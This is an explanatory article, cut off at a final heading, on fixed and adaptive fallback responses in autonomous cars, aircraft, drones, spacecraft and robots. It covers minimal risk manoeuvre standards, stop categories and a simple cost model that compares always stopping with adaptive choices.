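# Fixed and adaptive fallback behaviour in autonomous physical systems

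## What is a fallback, and what makes it fixed or adaptive?

A fallback is what an autonomous machine does when it can no longer operate as intended. Self-driving cars, drones, aircraft, spacecraft and robots all need one because parts break, weather worsens, and designers can't foresee every situation. A fallback is fixed, or pre-specified, if engineers decide the response at design time. It is adaptive if the machine works out, chooses or learns the response while running, based on what it senses at the time. Many machines use both kinds.

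Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 40 mph, or about 18 metres per second, when one of its short-range lidars stops working. Lidars measure distance by timing reflected laser pulses. In Waymo's newest robotaxis, the short-range lidars add accurate distances to what the camera images show, according to Waymo (2026). Without one of them, the taxi still has camera images of the lane beside it but measures distances less accurately. It has no driver to hand over to. It could carry on with its remaining sensors, slow down, pull onto the shoulder or brake where it is. Any of these might be right, depending on the road and the traffic, and braking to a halt in a fast lane can itself cause a crash.

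### The control loop and the three parts of a fallback

In normal operation, an autonomous machine repeats a loop, which *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes for robots in general. Sensors measure the machine and its surroundings. Software turns the measurements into a state estimate, a best guess at where the machine is, how it is moving and what is near it. A controller computes commands from that estimate and the goal, and actuators such as motors and brakes carry them out. The machine moves, and the sensors take new readings. In the cars that Waymo (2020) describes, perception software classifies the objects on the road and estimates their speed and heading, a second program predicts what they will do next, and a planner plots the car's path. A fault in one part of the loop affects the other parts. If a lidar fails, the state estimate gets worse and so do the commands,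 and the car's motion then changes what the other sensors can detect.

A fallback interrupts this loop. It has a trigger that starts it, a choice of response, and an end condition that determines when it is over. The first emergency use of Garmin's Autoland, a system that lands a light aircraft without a pilot's help, shows all three. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that on 20 December 2025 a King Air lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The trigger was the cabin altitude, a measure of the air pressure inside, passing a preset level. In response, the system selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, flew there and announced itself by radio. It finished, as Autoland always does, by braking to a stop on the runway and shutting down the engines.

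Both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks when Autoland announced "pilot incapacitation" over the radio. The system had responded to a pressure reading that made incapacitation the most likely situation but did not confirm it. The crew could have taken back the controls but chose to leave Autoland engaged. Their company gave reasons including icing, cloud, mountains and the "all-or-nothing" way the emergency system works.

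End conditions tend to leave a problem for other people to resolve. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice to pilots from the US aviation regulator, explains that the aircraft stays on the runway after landing and broadcasts every 90 seconds that it is disabled there. In Colorado, the controller had to close the airport and put other traffic on hold. Similarly, *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that someone must check why a stranded driverless car stopped, and then either return it to traffic or have it taken away.

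Each part also takes time. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) want manufacturers to record separately how long a car needs to detect a fault, begin its manoeuvre and reach its stopping place. The manoeuvre counts as timely only if the car completes it within the time it can tolerate the fault. The taxi travelling at 40 mph would cover about nine metres during a half-second delay in detection.

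### Safe states, design domains and ways of failing

A fallback should lead to a safe state, which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as one in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. Stopping is only one way to reach such a state. Many factory robots can simply switch off, but the King Air was at 23,000 feet, and its nearest safe state was a runway about twenty minutes away. A car can stop almost anywhere, but not every stop is safe. Engineers call the stable stop that ends an abandoned trip the minimal risk condition, and Stolte and colleagues note that it may still carry unacceptable risk. A car stopped just beyond a blind bend would be an example. ISO 21448 treats "safe state" and "minimal risk condition" as equivalent, while ISO/TR 4804 distinguishes them.

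Whether a risk is reasonable also depends on where and when the machine operates. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions engineers designed it for. Waymo defines its domain by geography, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving in June 2026. The draft requires manufacturers to describe the domain in similar terms, including the other road users a car will meet, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

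Engineers classify designs by what still works after a fault, but they use the terms for these classes loosely. Stolte and colleagues define the terms more precisely using two quantities. The first is operability, *o(f)*, for a given combination of faults *f*. It is 1 if the system stays in a safe state and still does its job, 0 if it stays safe but stops doing its job, and −1 otherwise. The second is available performance, which they compare with that of a fault-free system.

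A fail-operational design has *o(f)* = 1 and loses no performance. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes two onboard computers that normally share the work. If one develops a fault, the other takes over. This design is fail-operational if either computer can carry the full load alone. (In Waymo's 2020 report, the second computer's job was only to bring the car to a safe stop.) A fail-degraded design also has *o(f)* = 1 but loses some performance, as in the limp-home mode that lets a car with an engine fault finish its trip slowly. A fail-safe design, such as an electric steering motor that cuts its own torque when it detects a fault, has *o(f)* = 0. A design with *o(f)* = −1 is fail-unsafe.

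The label depends on the fault and on how much of the system it describes. Stolte and colleagues give the example of a car steered by two electric motors. If motor A fails and goes slack, that motor is fail-safe. The steering as a whole is fail-operational if motor B can supply all the torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if B supplies less but still enough to drive safely. Shinde and colleagues classify pulling over onto the shoulder as fail-degraded, but under stricter definitions it is fail-safe because the car stops driving.

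In *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, Ferreira and Fallahi (2026) argue that the fault alone cannot determine which of these a vehicle, such as the taxi with the dead lidar, should aim for. Their method, tried only on a synthetic vehicle model, assigns each fault one of three policies: continue as normal, drive on in a degraded way, or only stop. The policy then determines how much sensing must survive. They score each sensor's contribution to a task as a number *q* between 0 and 1 and combine the scores as 1 − (1 − *q*₁)(1 − *q*₂)…, a rule of thumb in which every extra sensor adds a little less.

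Suppose, using invented figures, that the taxi's cameras score 0.8 at detecting nearby cars, its lidar scores 0.5, and the two together score 0.9. Without the lidar, the taxi keeps 0.8, or 89 per cent of its original score. Now suppose the cameras cover only half of the area behind and to the right. They contribute 0.4 there, the full set scores 0.7, and losing the lidar leaves 57 per cent. If the taxi had to keep 75 per cent, it would pass overall but fail in that area. On an American road, the taxi usually has to cross to the right to reach the shoulder, so losing the lidar reduces its ability to pull over more than its ability to keep going straight.

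### Five grades between fixed and adaptive

A response can react to sensors without being adaptive. A car braking in a straight line adjusts its brakes continually, but its engineers still know beforehand that it will brake in a straight line. Designs differ in how much of the behaviour anyone can know before the event, and they fall into roughly five grades on that measure.

The most fixed kind of fallback is a single action. If Autoland loses its GPS signal, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns. Anyone who has read the description of this behaviour in the FAA's notice can predict what the aircraft will do.

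The next kind of fallback chooses from a fixed menu by a fixed rule. Stolte and colleagues describe an example, an emergency stop built by the German research project UNICAR*agil*. The normal driving software plans two paths, one for normal driving and one for an emergency, which ends in a stop. A selector passes on one of them, according to a health check on the car's subsystems. Engineers can list both options and every condition for switching. The emergency option itself is less fixed, because the driving software keeps replanning the path and a separate system, with its own obstacle detection, sets the speed along it. The car may therefore stop along a path planned by software that has since failed.

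In the middle of the scale, the machine computes a plan on the spot, within firm limits that engineers have set. Autoland chooses an airport this way. According to Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland*, the software weighs fuel, runway length, weather, terrain and other criteria, ranks the candidates and picks one in 0.8 seconds or less. Garmin's test pilots vetted the weights. The airport must have a published satellite-guided approach. The system also avoids prohibited airspace, according to *Emergency Autoland*, from the European regulator EASA. Nobody can list every flight that might result, but the designers know what the software optimises and what it ignores. According to the FAA's notice, Autoland does not check for closed runways, avoid other traffic or change its route when a controller asks.

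When a policy is learned before deployment, its rule comes from training rather than from an engineer, and engineers find out what it does largely by testing. Waymo's driving software is an example, since the company trains it on real and simulated driving and sends changes to the cars as tested releases. It is harder to say whether the fallback itself is learned. Waymo's 2020 report lists what the response depends on (the type of road, the traffic and the extent of the failure) but doesn't explain how the software weighs these factors.

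The most adaptive grade is a controller that changes itself in use. In the 2000s NASA flew a modified F-15 whose flight controls included neural networks that kept adjusting in flight to compensate for simulated faults, such as a jammed tail surface. Gao and colleagues distinguish this grade from the previous one, in which new observations can change a robot's next action but not its model's parameters. A controller like the F-15's changes the parameters too. Memory makes the distinction somewhat less clear, since a robot that stores records of earlier attempts can behave differently later without any change to its parameters.

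Regulators care about this boundary more than any other on the scale. In its roadmap for AI safety, the FAA calls the two sides "learned" and "learning" AI and wants separate assurance methods for each. In a passage quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, the agency says designers can check a learned system during design and validation. A learning system may drift after those checks, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that such drift can weaken the system's initial safety.

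A fallback's trigger and response can differ in how adaptive they are. Over Colorado, a fixed pressure threshold triggered a plan that the aircraft computed on the spot. Waymo's cars can do the reverse. In a snowstorm they make a simple manoeuvre, coming to a safe stop until conditions improve, but they rely on learned perception software to detect the storm. The manoeuvre is predictable, but its timing is much less so, because the car will stop unnecessarily if the software mistakes spray for snow.

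The response may also come from a different program. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) finds that sources disagree on whether the driving system or a separate one should stop the car. One way to separate them is to use a backup controller, a simpler, trusted program that takes over from a more capable one.

### Three causes

The most familiar reason for a fallback is a broken component, such as the dead lidar. ISO 26262, the car industry's main functional-safety standard, deals with these failures, and the usual remedy is redundancy. A machine may also need a fallback when every part works but conditions around it change and take it outside its design domain, as in the snowstorm.

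The third cause, covered by ISO 21448, is a design that works as built but is inadequate for the situation. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the form that Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator to recall 3,791 vehicles, identifies no broken part as the cause. The trigger worked in the sense that the car detected the water and reacted, but slowing down and driving on was the wrong response.

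When a driving function is inadequately designed, often nothing triggers the fallback. Shinde and colleagues write that a fallback activates when the function fails or leaves its design domain, and an inadequately designed function may do neither. Waymo's cars, for example, had been passing school buses with their stop arms out. According to a recall report to NHTSA, engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025 while analysing a rise in such events across the fleet. Spare hardware helps little, because two computers running the same software can be expected to have the same trouble. After Waymo published its account of the two computers, Fox News observed that a computer can function exactly as designed while the software has trouble with an unusual road. *Automated vehicles* draws a related lesson from nuclear power, where adding more copies of a safety system did not make failure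 extremely unlikely and plants needed backups of different designs.

A maker can quickly shrink the design domain so that its vehicles are no longer supposed to enter situations they have handled badly. Curry (2026), in *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*, reports that after 13 incidents involving construction zones, Waymo kept its cars off highways until it could update the software. On the day of the flood incident, the company had likewise changed its maps and weather controls to exclude times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall in May.

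## Which fixed responses do machines use today?

Narrowing a machine's design domain avoids some problems, but the machine still needs a response to the others. Most machines in service use one of a few responses that engineers specified in advance. A car's responses differ mainly in where it stops. A drone flies home or lands, a spacecraft turns towards the Sun and waits for instructions, and a robot arm stops moving, sometimes with its motors still powered.

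### Road vehicles

The usual reference for cars is SAE International's *J3016* (2021), which sets out the levels of driving automation. It defines the minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" to which a person or the driving system may bring a vehicle, after a fallback, to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue.

This leaves open where the car stops, which SAE International says depends on the failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time. The car may stop in the path it is already following, leave the active lanes first, or drive itself back to a depot. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car in a city centre has a failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and calls for emergency assistance.

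The level of automation determines who has to reach this condition. At level 3, the car does all the driving within its design domain, but a person must be ready to take over. After asking for help, the car keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then either drives on or brings it to a stop. At level 4, which includes driverless taxis, the car must be able to reach the condition by itself. While doing so, it may drive more slowly than usual and temporarily leave its design domain.

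The minimal risk manoeuvre, the driving that gets the car there, has had its own standard, ISO 23793-1, since July 2024. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) lists events that can start the manoeuvre, including a failed component, the risk of leaving the design domain and, at level 3, a person who does not take over when asked. ISO left it to each manufacturer to determine how a car should detect a failure and trigger the manoeuvre, because the industry has no agreed way of classifying the many possible cases.

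Under the standard, a car performing a minimal risk manoeuvre should stop in the safest way it can, which is often not the quickest. It keeps adjusting its speed and steering to lower the risk, and it may break traffic rules, for instance by stopping in a lane. Automatic collision avoidance runs in parallel. Once the manoeuvre has begun, the driving system cannot return to normal operation by itself. A temporary stop within the design domain doesn't count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, so whether a robotaxi waiting out a snowstorm is performing one could depend on how much snow its maker included in the domain.

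The original proposal for the standard had five types of manoeuvre, which the British standards body BSI lists in *ISO/TC 204 N 4732, ISO/NP 23793-1 Intelligent transport systems*. The last column below gives the abilities each definition implies.

| Type in the proposal | Where the car stops | What the car must still be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (straight stop) | Wherever braking alone takes it | Brake |
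| 2 (in-lane stop) | In the lane it was using | Brake, steer and locate the edges of its lane |
| 3 | In an adjacent lane | All of that, and check that the next lane is clear |
| 4 | On the shoulder | Find a clear stretch of shoulder and reach it |
| 5 | In a parking lane | Find a free space and reach it |

The numbering has since changed. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, which became a project in August 2024 as a second part of the standard, covers the shoulder stop as type 3. The published first part sets detailed requirements and tests only for the straight stop and the in-lane stop.

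### How a car selects its manoeuvre

Under the ISO standard, the driving system should select the type that best reduces risk, given the state of the vehicle and the traffic, but the standard does not provide a ready-made algorithm for this choice. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) describes a possible rule in more detail. The car finishes its trip, perhaps at a lower speed, if redundant parts allow it. Otherwise it tries to leave the driving lane and park, which requires steering, brakes, propulsion and the ability to detect other road users. If it cannot park, it makes a controlled stop in its path.

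One more layer below these handles failures that leave the driving system unable to control the car's motion. The vehicle itself then stops in its path, using what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy. SAE doesn't count this as a minimal risk manoeuvre, although the two might look the same to a driver behind.

The taxi with the failed lidar, travelling at 18 metres per second, can cross the lane to its right and stop on the shoulder if its other sensors can confirm that the lane is clear. Otherwise, it has to stop in its own lane. If it has also lost track of the lane markings, it can only stop in a straight line. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it needs six seconds and 54 metres to stop, so it will stay in its lane only if the road is straight for that distance.

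A car heading for the shoulder may find it blocked, and ISO's framework includes switching to another type of fallback during the manoeuvre. Earlier, in 2019, the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium asked standards bodies to determine when a car should stop where it is instead of trying to park. One of its examples is a car that loses main power in stop-and-go traffic and may drain its reserve battery before it reaches the roadside.

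The consortium therefore wants every car to keep enough power in reserve throughout the fallback to make a controlled stop. From 120 km/h, the same gentle braking takes 11 seconds and 185 metres, and the car needs power for its brakes, steering and sensors until it stops. A mechanical parking brake, or another device that needs no power, should then hold it in place.

BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in a glossary of automated driving, describes two vehicles that should stop in quite different ways. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder, slow down gently and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a town, with a damaged forward lidar, might halt at once. Speed explains much of the difference. At 15 km/h, the shuttle can stop within about three metres even with gentle braking, and the traffic behind it is probably slow too. To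 reach the kerb, it would have to keep driving with a poor view of what is ahead. The car has lost less of its sensing and would be in more danger if it stopped in its lane.

### The dispute over "minimal risk"

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has pointed out that the risk in a minimal risk condition need not be minimal. SAE's definition requires only that the stop is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. BSI's glossary was stricter in January 2020, when it defined the condition as one in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised", but by June the purpose was only to reduce the risk. A car stopped in a live lane at night can meet the looser definition if driving on would have been riskier.

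Writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society in 2022, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed splitting the term in two. The *attainable* condition is the best state the driving system can reach with whatever still works. The *expected* condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, ignoring any limits of the driving system. Under his proposal, the expected condition requires the car to at least stop outside the active lanes, unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it.

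Smith tests the distinction on three cases in which a car stops in a live lane. In the first, the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic. In the second, a blizzard or a crash makes a narrow road impassable. No driving system could have reached the shoulder in either case, so stopping in the lane is both the attainable and the expected condition. In the third, the car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may still be the best it can do, but the shoulder was reachable and the driving system failed to get there. Smith thinks this should count as a failure, even if such failures don't always deserve blame.

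He mainly argues that the levels of automation become circular without a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition. If the condition is whatever stop a given system can manage, a system that always brakes to a halt in its lane always reaches it and is therefore level 4. Yet the classic example of a level 3 system is one that stops if its driver doesn't respond but cannot reliably reach the shoulder. SAE's text is inconsistent on this point. A stop in the current path counts under its notes on the condition, but its notes on level 3 describe a system that reaches the condition only when a clear shoulder is available.

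The consortium, by contrast, insists that a stop in the car's path must be a valid minimal risk condition. Like Smith, it includes broken axles, flooded roads and sudden whiteouts among the reasons for such a stop. They disagree about stops caused by the driving system itself. If several redundant sensors report conflicting information, the consortium would have the car stop in its path and would count that as reaching the condition. Smith would count it as a failure whenever the road and the rest of the car allowed a stop on the shoulder. His rule prevents a maker from lowering the standard for its car by leaving out a backup sensor or power supply. Its weakness, which he concedes, is that someone has to decide where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins, which is unclear for parts such as a brake actuator.

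A single floor is also little help in deciding what a damaged car should do next. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions for different degradations. For example, a car that has lost one of several cameras might aim for a rest area, while one that has lost its forward view might only try to stop in its lane. Such a hierarchy suits a fixed response well because engineers can match each known degradation to a destination beforehand. The hierarchy is compatible with Smith's floor, which would mark the point below which a stop counts as a failure.

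In *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles*, García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues adapt a BSI ranking of stopping places by risk. It runs from designated parking areas, the least risky, through laybys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads and bus or cycle lanes to a stop that blocks traffic completely. Local geometry, weather, traffic and cargo can change a place's rank. For example, a narrow shoulder next to a barrier may offer no refuge.

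García and colleagues propose building better places to stop. One is an emergency refuge lane beyond the hard shoulder, with room for several vehicles. The other is a "safe harbour", a parking area on unused land at an interchange. The safe harbour keeps stopped cars away from traffic, but a damaged car may have to drive some distance to reach it, and the risk of that drive can make it the wrong choice. In 2023, for example, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with an injured pedestrian underneath it. The Connected Places Catapult, a UK innovation agency, had already used a single label, "MRX", for both the manoeuvre and the stop in a 2022 project on how to show that both are safe.

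In 2026, the UN's new rules for automated driving replaced the older term with "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, records a May amendment that changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one of the draft's tables. The site lists the final regulation as No. 185.

The new adjective resolves Koopman's objection but not Smith's. In *ADS* (2026), an April comment on the draft, SAE pointed out that makers would have to report when a car failed to reach the condition, but not when it reached the condition in an unsafe place. The draft also did not define an unsafe place. A car that stopped in a live lane could therefore have been recorded as a success.

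SAE also appears to have revised J3016 itself. GlobalAutoRegs reports that "SAE J3016-2026" is on the agenda of a UN working group that meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December, but the agenda doesn't show whether the definition has changed. The joint ISO version has been under revision since August 2023, according to *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The published ISO/SAE edition of the same title (2021) still has the status "to be revised".

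### Drones

A multirotor drone cannot wait in the air for long, because hovering drains its battery. Its usual fixed response is to return to its take-off point. PX4, an open-source drone autopilot, is a typical example. Under the defaults in its manual, it treats the link as lost after half a second without a signal from the pilot's transmitter. The drone then hovers for five seconds, climbs to a preset height (60 metres by default), flies straight to its take-off point or a closer landing point that the operator has marked, and lands. The operator has to set the height above every building and tree on the way, since the basic routine relies on height to avoid them.

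The low-battery response works in stages. At PX4's standard thresholds, the drone warns its pilot at 15 per cent charge, and the operator can set it to fly home at 7 per cent and land wherever it is at 5 per cent. A powered landing in an unplanned spot is better than a crash on the way home. Crossing a geofence, a virtual boundary around the permitted airspace, can also trigger a response. Depending on the setting, the drone may warn the pilot, hover, return, land or shut down its motors.

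If two of these triggers occur at once, PX4 applies the more severe response. For example, if one fault triggers a return and another triggers a landing, the drone lands. Some responses depend on parts that may have failed. A drone that has lost satellite positioning generally cannot find its way home and has to descend where it is. Similarly, a car that can't detect the shoulder has to stop in its lane.

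Larger unmanned aircraft share airspace with airliners, so air traffic controllers need to know what one will do if it loses its link to the pilot. The operator programs a lost-link route before the flight. If the link fails, the aircraft can transmit the code 7400, which the FAA reserves for this situation, and then fly that route. The controller cannot give the aircraft instructions but can move other traffic out of its way.

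### Spacecraft

A spacecraft's fixed response, safe mode, keeps it powered, warm enough and able to receive commands until engineers understand what has gone wrong, which may take days. A computer fault, a low battery or a loss of orientation can trigger it. Onboard software halts the planned sequence of commands and switches off the science instruments and other nonessential equipment. On a solar-powered craft, it then turns the panels towards the Sun. The craft sends a simple signal to Earth, if it can, and waits for commands.

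Another trigger covers a broken radio receiver, a fault the spacecraft may be unable to detect directly. NASA's probes carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, often after several days, the software acts as though the receiver has failed and switches to backup equipment. It does this even if the receiver works and the ground station has not sent a command.

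NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing old data and storing new commands at the same time. The software switched to the backup computer, which contacted Earth. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, and the team resumed the science programme on 7 July. Safe mode protected the probe, but the mission lost about three days of observations. Engineers may disable or replace the usual response during a manoeuvre such as entering orbit, when a pause could cause the mission to fail.

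### Industrial robot arms

An arm bolted to a factory floor can stand still, so the main design choice is whether and when to cut power to its motors. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, leaving the brakes to halt the arm. A category 1 stop uses the motors to bring the arm to rest under control, then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings the arm to rest under control but leaves the power on so that the motors can hold it in position.

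Category 0 depends on the fewest parts, but the arm may swing off its planned path as it stops. Category 1 keeps the motion under control as long as the motor drives still work. Category 2 allows the quickest restart, but a fault could move the arm again. Robot makers therefore add a monitor that cuts the power if the arm moves when it should be still.

A robot's emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. A person starts it, usually by hitting a red button, and someone must reset the button by hand before the robot can be restarted. A protective stop usually starts automatically, for instance when a worker opens a gate or walks through a light beam, and it keeps the robot's place in its program. On Universal Robots' arms, the emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, while the input for gates and light beams triggers a category 2 stop. This arrangement suits a factory where people enter the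 robot's area many times a day but rarely need the red button.

### What fixing the response buys

Engineers can test a fixed selection rule exhaustively if it is small enough. A selector that reads ten yes-or-no health signals has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible inputs, and a computer can run them all in moments. With thirty signals there are more than a billion. The manoeuvre is harder to test exhaustively, because speed, grip and traffic vary continuously. ISO's test methods for the straight and in-lane stops therefore specify particular test conditions. One test covers the basic manoeuvre, and in another a person takes over during it.

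A fixed response can also run on simple hardware that shares little with the system that has failed. A robot's emergency stop traditionally works through hard-wired relays, which cut the power whatever the robot's program is doing. A car's failure mitigation strategy is part of the vehicle rather than the driving system because it has to work after the driving system has failed. This advantage shrinks as the response becomes more complex. Stopping in a straight line needs little beyond the brakes and a stored command, but stopping on the shoulder needs perception nearly as good as normal driving does, and perception may be what has failed.

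People nearby can prepare for a machine's response if they know what it will be. A factory worker can learn that opening the gate stops the arm, and a controller who sees the code 7400 can look up the aircraft's route. Drivers around a robotaxi have less information. They may see from its hazard lights that something is wrong, but the same lights can be on whether the car is stopping in its lane or crossing two lanes to the shoulder.

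## When is a fixed response less safe than an adaptive one?

A fixed response fails when the safest action depends on a fact that its designers did not provide for. For example, a car that always brakes to a halt will do so even when a lorry is close behind. An adaptive response can take the lorry into account, but it fails if the system assesses the situation incorrectly, or assesses it correctly and then takes the wrong action. Which response is safer depends on how often each fails and how much harm its failures cause.

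### A model with two situations

Suppose the taxi that has lost a lidar can either stop in its lane or move to the shoulder. In situation A, a motorcyclist is riding in the lane the taxi would have to cross, so stopping is better. In situation B, that lane is clear and a lorry is following closely, so moving is better. The harm values below are invented and in arbitrary units.

| | A: stopping is best | B: moving is best |
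|---|---|---|
| The taxi stops | 1 | 10 |
| The taxi moves | 100 | 1 |

Let *p* be the probability of situation A when the taxi needs a fallback. A taxi that always stops has an average loss of *p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 9*p*. An adaptive taxi tries to identify the situation and errs with probability *e*. Its loss is 1 when it is right. When it is wrong, its loss is 100 in A, where it drives into the motorcyclist's path, and 10 in B, where it stops in front of the lorry. Its average loss is therefore (1 − *e*) + *e*[100*p* + 10(1 − *p*)], which simplifies to 1 + *e*(9 + 90*p*).

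Adapting has the lower average loss when *e* is below (1 − *p*)/(1 + 10*p*). At *p* = 0.9, always stopping has an average loss of 1.9, and adapting is better only if *e* is below 1 per cent. The limit is about 8 per cent at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.09 per cent at *p* = 0.99. These limits are strict because a wrong move in A adds 99 to the loss, while a correct move in B reduces it by only 9, so one wrong move cancels out eleven correct ones.

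Engineers can bias the taxi towards stopping, so that it moves wrongly less often than it stops unnecessarily. Suppose that, at *p* = 0.9, it moves wrongly in one A situation in a thousand but stops unnecessarily in half of all B situations. It then gets about 5 per cent of situations wrong, yet its average cost is 1.54, well below 1.9, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether adapting is safer.

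Designers could also make the machine always move. The expected harm is then 1 + 99*p*, which is lower than that of always stopping if *p* is below 1/12. A machine that can rarely stop safely may therefore need a different fixed response rather than adaptation. Adapting helps most when neither fixed response is clearly safer. At *p* = 1/12, an adaptive taxi would do better than both fixed rules even if it misread almost half of the situations.

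### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that someone has already listed the situations and their costs. Designers of real machines have no complete list, and they have no estimate of *p* or *e* for a situation nobody has thought of. In such a situation, a fixed response works only if its action happens to be suitable, and an adaptive one works only if its judgement carries over from the situations in its design or training.

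The model also treats *e* as a constant, but the fault that triggers the fallback can make errors more likely. Suppose the taxi misreads 0.5 per cent of situations with all its sensors working and 3 per cent without the lidar. At *p* = 0.9, its average cost rises from 1.45 to 3.7, and always stopping becomes the better choice. Engineers therefore need to measure *e* with the fault present. Errors can also cluster. A 1 per cent error rate could come from occasional mistakes anywhere, or from one junction where every taxi running the same software makes the same mistake.

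Finally, the model omits the value of predictability, although people nearby can prepare for a response they expect. At *p* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.5 per cent, the adaptive taxi is ahead by only 0.45, so a little extra harm from surprising other drivers would cancel its advantage.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aircraft in flight, like the King Air over Colorado, is not safe until it has landed. Suppose a light aircraft's engine fails 3,000 feet above the ground, and the aircraft glides nine feet forward for every foot it descends. In still air it can glide about five miles, or less if it has to turn. A fixed rule to return to the departure airport would work from three miles away and fail from eight, and a headwind would shorten the range. Designers can make the rule account for height, distance and wind, but the aircraft is then close to computing its own plan.

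A spacecraft entering orbit must slow down while it is near the planet. Japan's Akatsuki probe flew past Venus in December 2010 after its engine shut down less than three minutes into a burn planned to last about twelve. It did not reach orbit until five years later.

Engineers may replace safe mode during such a burn because of this risk, but the risk is not a strong argument for an adaptive response. They know in advance when the burn will happen, so the replacement can also be fixed, such as switching to a backup computer and restarting the engine. In the model's terms, *p* is close to 0 during the burn and close to 1 for most of the mission, and the spacecraft needs only a clock to tell which value applies.

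Walking robots are harder to plan for, because the danger of stopping changes from one moment to the next. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem the "fail-passive gap". Conventional machine-safety standards assume that a machine without power is harmless, but a two-legged robot without power falls over. Its safe state is standing still under active control, which requires its sensors, software and motors to keep working.

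Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early version of the company's humanoid robot, Digit, that used an external safety controller and fell if it had communication problems. The company later put a safety computer on board and added a category 1 stop, which brings Digit to rest under control before its power goes off.

A controlled stop can still cause a fall if it is too abrupt. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, a walking robot generally has to finish the step before it can stand still. Ding and colleagues at Siemens tested a Unitree G1 humanoid in a work area of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain across the open side. They estimated that the robot might take about 1.1 seconds to stop after someone crossed the curtain, mostly because it needs time to reach a balanced standstill. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the speed the relevant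 standard assumes, would cover nearly 1.8 metres in that time.

They also cut the robot's communications in twelve trials, and each time it reached a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence. With no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is 22 per cent for twelve trials. Gao and colleagues give this formula in their survey of robotics.

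In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) examined how often a fixed stop works on the same model of robot. Their stop brings the G1 to a standing pose with its arms in a set position, regardless of nearby objects. They define a state as "stoppable" if the robot is likely enough to reach that pose without falling, hitting anything or exceeding a joint limit.

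To find the states from which the robot could stop safely, the researchers took runs of a task in which the robot picks an object from a conveyor, carries it and puts it down. They simulated a stop from many moments in each run. When they sampled the moments evenly, roughly 28 to 35 per cent of the stops ended in a fall or a collision. In the typical failure, the robot's legs stayed still and its upper body hit something while moving to the standing pose. Stopping was much safer when the robot was walking between the pick-up and drop-off points. These percentages apply to one robot doing one task, but they show how much the safety of a fixed action can depend on where the robot is when the action begins.

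When Sun and colleagues increased the floor friction in the simulation, the share of unsafe stops rose from 30.5 to 36.8 per cent, because the feet gripped the floor and the sudden braking tipped the robot over. According to *Knowing Their Limits*, from Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, a slippery floor, people nearby or an object in the robot's hands can also make the stop risky. Once the robot is standing in its neutral pose, someone may still have to attach it to a support harness before switching it off.

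Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility's newest robot, Digit 5, moves out of the way, stops or sits down depending on the kind of human presence it detects. A seated robot has less far to fall, but sitting down takes time and clear floor space. For a robot that is already falling, the learned controller in *SafeFall* (2025) reduced peak contact force in simulation by 68 per cent compared with the robot's normal controller.

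### The standard for robots that balance

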